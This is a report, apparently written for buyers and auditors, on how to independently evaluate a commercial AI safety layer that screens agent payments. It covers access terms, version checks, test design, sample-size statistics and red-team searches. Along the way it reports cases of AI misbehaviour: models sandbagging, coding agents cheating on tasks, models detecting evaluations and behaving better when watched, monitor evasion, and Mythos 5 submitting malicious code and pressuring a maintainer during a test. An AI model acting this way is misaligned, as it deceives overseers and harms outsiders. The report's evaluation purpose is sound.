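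None of these experiments involved a commercial safety layer, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tried to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests, used ten models and one team of investigators, and states that it can't estimate a detection rate. Still, the results suggest that the reviewer should begin with many test cases and the score for each, then ask for access to internals when a miss needs explaining or when outputs can't settle a question, such as whether there were undisclosed test runs.

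Deeper access can also make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that audit reports based on a model's outputs cited 3.87 pieces of evidence on average, while reports based on its internals cited 10.13. When the researchers shuffled the internal evidence so that it was no longer relevant, the reports still cited 9.65. A buyer who reads that a reviewer "examined the model's internals" should ask which conclusion would have been different without that examination.

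Background material can shift the findings too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditors also received a real software project for inspiration, the average score in one pairing of auditor and agent fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they received records of the agent's earlier behaviour on a similar test, the score in another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and a summary of the earlier test was enough to produce most of that effect. The agents themselves were the same throughout. The experiment found no consistent effect on two other behaviours. If human reviewers are at all like this, a vendor can influence the result through its choice of documents without saying anything false. The reviewer can guard against this by testing once before opening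 the vendor's files and again afterwards, and reporting both sets of results.

### What protects the vendor's secrets, and at what cost

The cheapest protection is a non-disclosure agreement. It takes a few hours of lawyers' time, but it can only punish leaks, not prevent them. It also can't stop a court from ordering disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report after a data breach. The vendor therefore has reason to care about what the reviewer writes down as well as whom the reviewer talks to. The agreement also has to exempt the findings that the reviewer will publish.

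A reading room keeps documents from leaving the building. In US patent lawsuits, the other side's experts may read source code on a secured computer without taking copies, and somebody logs each visit. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. The hypothetical vendor could show its threshold and rules this way, but it would need to provide a room, a computer and a supervisor. The reviewer would work more slowly than at home and may overhear things unrelated to the claim. For the most sensitive material, a reading room is safer than remote access because nobody has to send passwords or files over the internet.

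With a restricted interface, the reviewer can work remotely and see the score for each action but not the formula behind it. This gives the formula only limited protection. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra also wrote an imitation of each model from its predictions alone, usually in about 15 minutes. On average, the imitations accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. If the vendor's index is similarly simple, anyone who can query it freely and see the scores can copy most of it. A vendor that already shows scores to its customers therefore gains little by hiding them from a reviewer. A vendor that keeps its scores private can have the reviewer promise to delete any imitation after the review.

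A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. In principle, the vendor could load its layer, the reviewer could load the tests, and only the results would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time. An enclave also suits running a fixed set of test cases better than exploring the system for ways to attack it.

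Cryptographic proofs go further. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor could prove that a particular version of its layer blocked 1,998 of 2,000 given cases without revealing anything else about the layer. The computation is still too heavy for large models. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method that saves the auditor work. To pin down a rate to within a margin g, an auditor normally has to evaluate a number of cases proportional to 1/g². If the developer does the evaluating and answers the auditor's follow-up questions, the auditor need only evaluate a number proportional to 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, leaving aside constant factors. (The saving is smaller for rates close to zero, such as the vendor's miss rate, because ordinary sampling is already cheaper there.)

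The auditor still has to collect the full sample and send it to the developer, who then knows all the test cases. A proof can show only that somebody counted correctly, not that the cases resemble the buyer's invoices or that the people who labelled them "harmful" were right.

For a product of this size, the vendor could meet most of the access request with older methods: a non-disclosure agreement, a few days in a reading room to inspect the threshold and rules, and a reviewer's account that shows scores. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs make more sense for a developer whose model cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

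### The reviewer's own secrets

The reviewer also needs to keep the test cases private, because a vendor that sees them can fix only those cases. If the tests run on the vendor's servers, the vendor can record every one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The reviewer needs to know how the layer works, and the vendor wants to know what the reviewer is doing, at least to be sure that nobody is misusing the access.

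Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. One proposal would require the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code. Those based on zero-knowledge proofs assume that the developer will see the whole audit. In a trial with an enclave, however, the developer had to reveal its model's architecture. Some companies promise not to store what certain customers send, but an evaluator may have no way to verify this. Because of that risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles away from OpenAI's servers.

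Keeping the tests secret from the developer can make a review worse, though. After the group now called METR had audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more if it had known the auditors' methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can give most of that help without seeing the tests, by telling evaluators more about the system. The reviewer of the vendor's layer could also show the vendor 200 of the 2,000 cases after the first results, to clear up misunderstandings, and then never use those 200 again.

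A neutral host would solve much of the problem. The vendor's layer is small enough to run on a computer that belongs to neither side, such as one at an escrow company that already stores software for business customers. This would keep the vendor from seeing the tests and the reviewer from taking a copy of the layer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting "canary" data among the tests, meaning distinctive items that can later reveal whether the developer has trained on them. The reviewer could invent a supplier with an odd name and use it in several fraudulent invoices. If a later version of the layer rates that supplier's invoices as much more suspicious than those from other invented suppliers, the vendor has probably seen the tests.

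Outsiders cannot judge the quality of hidden tests. But the second team that rechecks part of the reviewer's work can see them, and the reviewer can publish them once they are too old to reuse.

### Confirming that the tested version is the one in use

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An "experimental" version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking. The version Meta released for download later ranked far lower. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have attributed the ranking to the wrong model.

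Volkswagen secretly made some of its cars behave differently during official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars' software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and let the emission controls underperform outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

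Three checks together make it hard to hide a swap between the tested system and the live one. The first uses a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the contents. Before the tests, the vendor computes hashes for the model, the rule set and the threshold file, and the reviewer records them. During the buyer's contract, somebody computes them again on the live system. The hashes reveal nothing about how the layer works, like the arbitrary version numbers Bucknall and colleagues recommend.

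A matching hash shows that the right file is on the machine but not that the machine is using it. The second check therefore covers configuration records, which list the settings in force, the programs connected to the layer and the date of each change. These settings matter as much as the model: in METR's test at Anthropic, one environment variable was enough to hide traffic from the monitors, and this would not have changed the monitoring model's hash.

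The third check tests the live system's behaviour. The obvious method is to send the same test actions through it every month, but the vendor could learn to recognise them. It is safer to work in the other direction. The reviewer picks 300 real actions at random from the buyer's log, runs them through the stored copy of the tested version and compares the decisions. The vendor can't prepare for this because nobody knows in advance which actions the reviewer will pick. If the live version decides differently on 1% of actions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will show it. Comparing scores works even better, since retraining usually shifts nearly all of them a little. (If the layer gives slightly different scores to the same action each time, the reviewer has to measure that variation first.)

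One in 10,000 actions by the buyer's agents is harmful. A change that affects only that share of actions would go undetected in a sample of 300 about 97% of the time. Comparing file hashes can detect a change that small, and replaying actions can reveal that a server isn't running the file with the right hash.

The vendor will sometimes have good reason to change the layer, for instance to block a new kind of fraud within hours. The contract can allow such changes as long as the vendor records a new version number and tells the buyer.

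### When the vendor refuses

Some vendor refusals do little harm to the review. If the vendor won't let its source code leave the building but offers a reading room, the reviewer loses only time. The buyer can also supply evidence without the vendor's permission, such as its own logs, its bank records and the results of a month in silent mode. With those and the customer interface, the reviewer can estimate the miss rate, count the harmless actions the layer blocks and look for payments that bypass it.

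If a vendor refuses access without offering an alternative or an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditing standards allow, and a neutral party to settle disputes. Like a refusal to be tested at all, such a refusal should count against the vendor only if makers of bad layers would refuse more often than makers of good ones. For example, if makers of bad layers were twice as likely to withhold the records of earlier test runs, withholding them would lower the buyer's confidence after an independent pass from 79% to about 66%.

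The reviewer shouldn't turn a refusal into a finding that the layer is unsafe. What the reviewer can do is name each item the vendor withheld and the part of the claim that depends on it:

Between 1 and 28 February, the reviewer submitted 2,000 new cases through the customer interface, and the layer missed three. The vendor declined to show its blocking threshold, its rule set or the records of its earlier tests, and offered no other way to check them. The reviewer therefore can't tell whether the index measures harm, or whether the layer still has the settings it had in February.

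## Designing the tests: benchmarks, baselines and sample size

Once reviewers have access, they next decide which actions to submit to the layer, what to compare the results with and how many cases to run. The vendor's own test is little help, because 2,000 cases are too few to establish a 99.9% catch rate, even if every case is good.

### Where the cases come from

The cheapest source of tests is a public benchmark, which any reviewer can download and for which other products often have published scores. Vendors can also download it and adjust a product until it scores well. Test material can also end up in a system's training data by accident, a problem known as contamination, because people copy popular benchmarks across the internet and developers train models on data collected there. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard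 measure for new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different benchmark.

Contamination may also inflate safety filters' scores on public prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while one of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 percentage points. Contamination could explain the drop, but many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research, which may be harder for any filter. To separate the two explanations, a reviewer can write fresh cases in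 the style of the public ones and have people confirm that they are equally hard. If a filter still scores lower on the fresh cases, the gap isn't due to difficulty.

*GuardNet* (2026) gives a more extreme example, though its developers were promoting their own detector. The paper reports that a rival detector scored a perfect 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 examples that were new to it. Those 200 examples came from JailbreakBench, which Young had counted among the public collections. The same test can therefore be contaminated for one product and new to an older one, so the reviewer has to check when the vendor last trained or adjusted the layer.

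A private held-out test, which the vendor never sees, avoids this problem. NIST has started a programme that hosts such tests. According to the *AITE Overview*, organisations can submit data or models, and NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the submitter's name. Participants therefore can't hide a bad score, whereas vendors could with the legal research benchmark. The first three tasks cover quantum devices, human genomes and public safety imagery, so they are no use to this buyer, but a group of banks could submit a payments test.

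Even a private test measures performance only on its own mix of cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. But without evidence linking the test cases to the deployment, a perfect test score puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

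The third option is to build the test from the buyer's own work. The reviewer can alter past invoices so that paying each one would send the wrong amount or pay the wrong party, and add any mistakes the agents have made. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which offers a four-stage method for building such assessments.

| Source of the cases | Best use | Main weakness |
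|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Comparing products quickly and cheaply | The vendor may have tuned its product to it |
| Private held-out test | Detecting such tuning | The cases may not resemble the buyer's work |
| Test built for the deployment | Estimating how the layer will perform for this buyer | It costs the most, and no other product has a score on it |

Reviewers can also unintentionally tune a test to its results by adjusting the settings or grading until the numbers look sensible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government institutes from ten members including Britain, the United States and Kenya completed in July 2026, has a rule against this. Evaluators divide the cases into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that they don't look at until the final run. The Network calls reusing the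 tuning cases for the final result one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

The guidance covers automatically graded tests of what models can do and expressly leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards. It says that many of its practices apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the members plan to give agents particular attention next. The three-way split still makes sense for a safety layer, but in different proportions. Tuning takes most of the cases when the evaluator has to find out how to get the best from a model. For a safety layer, a few hundred cases are enough to set the blocking threshold and fix the grading, and the final run needs thousands.

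### What the layer adds

To isolate the layer's effect, the reviewer runs the same cases through the system without any safeguards, with ordinary safeguards, with the new layer, and with both together. Suppose two competing layers, A and B, produce these results on 2,000 harmful payments:

| Set-up | Payments that go through with layer A | Payments that go through with layer B |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2,000 | 2,000 |
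| Payment caps and supplier list only | 200 | 200 |
| New layer only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 20 |

Each layer catches 99% by itself. The caps and the supplier list would have stopped every payment that layer A misses, but all the payments that layer B misses are among the 200 hard cases. Layer B therefore misses 10% of the payments the buyer needs it to catch, and lets one through every month. Only the last row shows the difference between the two products.

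The first row checks the test itself. If a harmful payment fails with all the safeguards off, perhaps because of an invalid account number, the layer should not be credited with stopping it. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets a similar rule for tests submitted to AISI. The test's developer must show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one example, and must check the logs for tool failures.

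The buyer might also want to know whether a cheaper product, such as a general-purpose language model instructed to flag suspicious payments, would do as well. For a fair comparison, the reviewer has to spend similar effort on tuning both, which vendors rarely do for a competitor. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how much effort to spend on each system as a key question. The reviewer should also set both products to block the same share of harmless actions, because any filter can catch more harmful ones by blocking more.

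Using the same cases for both products makes the comparison sharper. Suppose both stop 1,978 of the 2,000 payments and both miss four. The new layer alone stops another 15, and the cheap filter alone stops the remaining three. Only the 18 disagreements show which is better. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare filters, squares the difference between the two kinds of disagreement and divides by their sum:

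(15 − 3)² ÷ (15 + 3) = 8

If the products were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the new layer is probably better on cases like these. The buyer can decide whether 12 extra catches in 2,000 are worth its price.

### How much 2,000 clean cases establish

If a layer misses a share p of harmful actions, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A layer that misses 0.14%, and so falls short of the vendor's claim, still has about a 6% chance of a clean result on 2,000 cases. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

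upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the first form for any confidence level, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the approximation. For 2,000 cases the bound is about 0.15%, so the vendor's test supports a catch rate of at least 99.85%, not the advertised 99.9%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a clean result on 2,995 cases. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion runs.

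The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they are drawn at random from the same mix of harmful actions the buyer will face, that the reviewer notices every miss, and that the number of cases was fixed in advance. Real cases would match the buyer's mix best, but the buyer's agents propose only 100 harmful actions a month, so collecting 3,000 would take two and a half years. The reviewer therefore has to construct most of the cases.

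Fewer than six misses in 2,000 new cases wouldn't refute the rewritten claim, but they wouldn't establish it either:

| Misses | Upper bound after 2,000 cases | Cases needed to establish a miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.24% | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 0.39% | about 7,750 |
| 5 | 0.52% | about 10,510 |

If the layer misses three of 2,000, for example, the buyer can be 95% confident only that it will let through no more than about one harmful action every two and a half months, instead of one every ten months. The reviewer should report that the test neither refuted nor established the claim.

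A small test is also unfair to good vendors. A layer that misses 0.02% of cases, a fifth of the claimed rate, has only a 55% chance of catching all 3,000. If the reviewer ran 10,510 cases and allowed five misses, that layer would pass 98% of the time, while a layer that misses just over 0.1% would still fail about 95% of the time. The vendor therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

The 2,000 clean cases are still useful evidence. Kaur argues that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks, because a clean result is strong evidence against high failure rates, even though it is weak evidence about low ones. If the vendor's cases were independent and representative, and it had reported every run, the clean result would favour a miss rate of 0.1% over one of 0.5% by about 3,000 to 1, but over one of 0.2% by only about 7 to 1. Kaur also links the sample size needed to how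 bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who initially considers miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, and a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay, would need 9,204 clean cases.

The buyer cares most about the ten harmful actions a month that the existing controls don't stop. A sample of 2,000 cases in the buyer's usual mix includes only 200 such actions. Even if the layer misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.5%, which is too high to establish the claim that it stops at least 99%. Establishing that claim would take 299 such actions without a miss. The reviewer can write these cases directly or get them by running about 3,000 cases in the usual mix.

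### When 2,000 cases count as 185

The sums above treat each case as a fresh draw, but people who need 2,000 cases usually write a few dozen templates and vary the names and amounts. If the layer recognises one fake invoice from a template, it will probably recognise the others, so each extra copy adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

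effective sample = number of cases ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The correlation is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the vendor's 2,000 cases came from 40 templates with 50 variations each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the effective sample size is 2,000 / 10.8, or about 185. With no misses in 185 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.6%, or 16 times the rate the vendor claims.

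Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect measures how much an estimate varies, not the chance of zero misses. A beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own miss rate, yields an upper bound of about 0.7% for the same correlation. If ρ were 1, the 2,000 cases would count as only 40 independent cases, and the bound would be 7.2%. The vendor's result doesn't establish 99.9% under any of these assumptions.

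The correlation between misses is hard to measure when there are none. The reviewer could look at how closely the integrity scores cluster within each template, but this gives only a rough indication. It is safer to write more templates. To reach an effective sample of 3,000 at the same correlation, the reviewer would need 32,400 cases at 50 per template, but only 3,600 at two per template. The second design needs less computing but more writing, because it requires 1,800 templates instead of 648.

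Running the same case several times raises the same issue. The Network recommends repeated trials because a language model can answer differently each time, even at its most predictable setting. But if the layer gives the same result every time, 400 cases run five times each still count as only 400 cases, and a test with no misses can only put an upper bound of 0.75% on the miss rate. Kaur found this ambiguity between cases and runs in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The report counted four harmful results from 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to harmful answers, but not how many of the answers users receive would be harmful.

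Repeated runs also matter if the agent retries after a block. Suppose the layer has an independent 99% chance of stopping a particular bad payment on each attempt. If the agent tries four times, the probability that the payment goes through is 1 − 0.99⁴, or almost 4%. Some developers allow for retries by counting a success if any of several attempts works. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found one published result that used 30 attempts per task and another that used between 5 and 30. The paper warns against treating such attempts as independent trials, and notes that a reported 0% without a denominator may not mean zero events.

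The reviewer also has to decide in advance when to stop, because a bad layer will eventually pass if the vendor can keep fixing it and restarting the count. Each fixed version needs new test cases. A reviewer who wants to check the results along the way can use "anytime-valid" bounds, which remain correct however often the reviewer looks but require somewhat more cases.

Bounds of this kind also exist for types of failure that haven't appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops one and tests it on 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the researchers could calculate the true probability. Some of these bounds start from the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once. A reviewer who tested 3,000 randomly chosen cases and found 12 types of failure that occurred only once would have reason to keep testing, because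 the chance of a new type in the next case would be roughly 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%, before adding a margin for error.

### The cost of false blocks

Of the buyer's million actions a month, 999,900 are harmless. If the layer wrongly blocks 1% of them, the staff receive about 10,000 false blocks along with some 100 true ones. The formula needs only the number of actions and the two error rates:

share of blocks that are right = (harmful × catch rate) ÷ (harmful × catch rate + harmless × false-block rate)

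| Harmless actions blocked | False blocks a month | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.4%, as with Anthropic's classifier | about 4,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 0.1%, the limit in the rewritten claim | about 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

Reviewing 10,000 false blocks a month at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, or two full-time jobs. Staff who find that 100 of every 101 blocks are mistakes may also start approving the blocked actions without reading them, as Anthropic's paid testers increasingly did with requests for approval. A high false-block rate can therefore let through harmful actions that the layer correctly blocked.

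Developers of real systems sometimes accept many false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimated that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 responded to about 5% of ordinary queries at its release, and thought this reasonable given their purpose. But those users still got an answer from a weaker model, whereas the buyer's blocked invoices would stay unpaid until somebody looked at them.

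Accuracy, the share of all actions that a filter judges correctly, hides this problem. A layer that blocked nothing would judge 99.99% of this buyer's actions correctly. Young found that the LlamaGuard models come close to this in practice, classifying 97–99% of harmless prompts correctly but detecting only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. The reviewer should always report the two error rates separately.

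False blocks take much less work to measure than misses. During the month in silent mode, the layer records which actions it would have blocked, and staff need to check only those. If the false-block rate is near the limit, they will have to read about 1,100 actions.

### Grading errors and weak tests

A person or a program has to judge whether each action was harmful and whether the layer allowed it. When only one action in 10,000 is harmful, even a very accurate grader can badly distort the result. Suppose a language model labels all the actions from the month in silent mode and wrongly calls 0.1% of the harmless ones harmful. That adds 1,000 mislabeled actions to the 100 that really were harmful. A perfect layer would allow all 1,000, so it would appear to catch only 9% of harmful actions.

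Graders that overlook misses cause the opposite error. If the grader notices only half of them, the reviewer has to divide the upper bound on the miss rate by 0.5, so 3,000 cases with no recorded misses support a bound of 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

The Network wants evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample also has to be large. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check in which an automated evaluator made no false detections in 20 tries, and calculates that the true false-detection rate could still be as high as 13.9%. Black and colleagues advise test developers against having a model rate answers on a numerical scale, and would use model grading only to check whether an answer matches a known correct one. For payments, the reviewer can avoid most of the problem by reading the test bank's records, which show whether the money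 moved.

A test can also be too easy because of poor elicitation, meaning that the reviewer didn't bring out the full ability of the AI system that produced the harmful actions. If an old or badly instructed model writes the fake invoices, the layer will face clumsier fakes than a fraudster would send. The Network recommends adjusting the model's instructions and amount of reasoning, recording every change and its effect, and documenting whether the model's own safeguards were on. If they were, the agent may refuse to attempt the bad payment, and the layer will be wrongly credited with stopping it.

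The budget given to a model also affects its test results. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that an AI model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Even with the cap, two new models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, and without it their success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate. A reviewer who limits the attacking model to save money should state the limit next to the result.

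### Models that recognise tests

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

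A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting almost nothing about how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed when it recognised a test, or in which direction. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, an AI judge found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced one of its choices.

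In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, describes it as very tentative, and used a much blunter hint than most tests contain.

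The hypothetical buyer's agents might likewise make fewer bad payments in a test than at work. The reviewer can avoid much of this problem by submitting ready-made harmful actions directly to the layer, so that the agents' good behaviour can't hide the layer's misses. The month in silent mode uses real work, with nothing artificial for an agent to detect. However, the layer may contain its own language model, which might give a fake invoice a low score because it looks like a test, making the layer seem better than it is. To check, the reviewer can submit harmless invoices with the same artificial features and see whether the layer blocks those too.

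The reviewer can measure how signs of a test affect agents by running the same tasks with and without them, as peralice did. The Network asks evaluators to report any suspicion that a model voices, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Bad behaviour still counts if the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

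### Organising the search for weaknesses

Random cases measure how often the layer misses mistakes. For fraud, the rewritten claim is that a skilled team with two weeks of access will find no attack that works twice. Testing this requires people who choose each attempt based on the result of the last one, and the reviewer must set their instructions, time and stopping rule before they start.

How much the testers know affects what their result means. The reviewer could give one team only what a fraudster could learn from outside, and give a second team the vendor's documentation, rules and scores. If the informed team can't get past the layer, that is better evidence that the layer is strong than if the uninformed team can't. If only the informed team gets past it, the layer's protection depends on secrets that could leak.

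AISI's *Early lessons* describes two kinds of instructions for testers. In scenario-based probing, testers work through fairly well-defined steps, such as trying to change a particular supplier's bank details. In goal-based probing, they get only an aim, such as moving money to an account of their own, and choose how to pursue it. Scenarios make it easier to show that the team covered every harm in the claim, open goals are more likely to reveal something the reviewer hadn't thought of, and a two-week test can include both.

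Two weeks is not especially long. At the time of *Early lessons*, AISI allowed a few days for automated tests, one or two weeks for a standard assessment with some expert attacks, and several weeks for the most thorough assessment. It moved to a longer assessment when a shorter one produced concerning or surprising results. The team for this layer should include people who know payment fraud and people who break into AI agents. They should be free to use AI models, since fraudsters will use them too.

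The stopping rule should let the team work for the full two weeks even if it finds an attack on the second day. The first attack that works twice is enough to refute the claim, but the vendor also needs to know whether there are others. The rule also prevents the vendor from ending the test early and advertising a clean result if the team finds nothing in the first week. AISI writes its methods and a draft of the report before it gets access to a model, so that time pressure doesn't shape the test.

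The tests also must not harm outsiders. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The buyer's test copy should therefore use a dummy bank that can't move real money and have no connection to real suppliers.

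After the tests, the reviewer should report how many people took part, their experience, the hours they worked, what they knew, which AI models they used and how much computing they paid for, because "red-teamed by experts" could describe an afternoon or three months. The effort needed to break a system can itself be a useful result, since a buyer can compare it with what a successful fraud would be worth. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

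### What a failed search proves

If the team finds no attack, the reviewer knows only that this team didn't find one with the information and time it had. Many published defences have failed when independent testers attacked them, so an unsuccessful search by the vendor's own staff deserves little weight.

To judge how much weight an outside team's failed search deserves, the reviewer needs to know how often the team finds weaknesses that exist. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here means a copy of the layer with known weaknesses. The buyer already has one, the test copy with ten planted faults that was used to help choose the team. Suppose the team found nine of the ten, would find a real weakness 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about a sound layer 10% of the time. If the buyer was initially 30% confident that no attack works twice, a failed search would raise that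 to 79%, as much as a pass from the independent tester did for the original claim. If the team had found only three of the ten, a failed search would raise the buyer's confidence to 36%.

Ten faults is a small sample. A team that finds nine of them might find only 61% of such faults in the long run (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval), and a search that found nothing would then justify 49% confidence rather than 79%.

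The number of attempts also overstates the evidence. An expert who submits 500 payments and learns from each block has made one search, not 500 independent tests, so the formula for random cases would give a meaningless upper bound of 0.6%. For a second trial, a different team has to start from scratch. AISI's tests show why repetition helps. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. At that rate, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and a tester who stopped after those failures would have reported that the model couldn't do it.

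More elaborate statistics still require judgement. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, but warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

A failed search also loses value as attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models were well above that trend. Even at the pace estimated in February, a year after the search a fraudster's AI model could handle tasks nearly six times as long. The buyer's contract should therefore require a new search at least once a year, using the strongest models available at the time.

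## Peer review, replication and machine-checked proof

The tests give the reviewer counts of misses and false blocks, and a record of what the attack team tried. Other specialists can check these results by reading the report or rerunning the tests. They can also prove mathematically that a few parts of the layer behave as specified.

### What expert readers catch

Suppose the vendor writes up its 2,000 clean cases and submits the paper to a scientific conference. In peer review, specialists who had no part in the work read the paper and advise the organisers whether to accept it. Good reviewers would notice that 2,000 clean cases support a catch rate of 99.85% rather than 99.9%, that the paper doesn't define "harmful", and that it has no baseline. But they normally see only the paper, so they couldn't tell if the vendor had left out eight worse test runs.

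Peer reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees and compared the decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report on the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

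| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different ones if the conference had repeated its review. Most of the disagreement was about merit rather than errors. In 2021 the two committees split on 203 papers, and the organisers rejected only four of these for a fatal flaw, though nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed. One of the four had been recommended as a "spotlight", an honour that went to about one accepted paper in nine.

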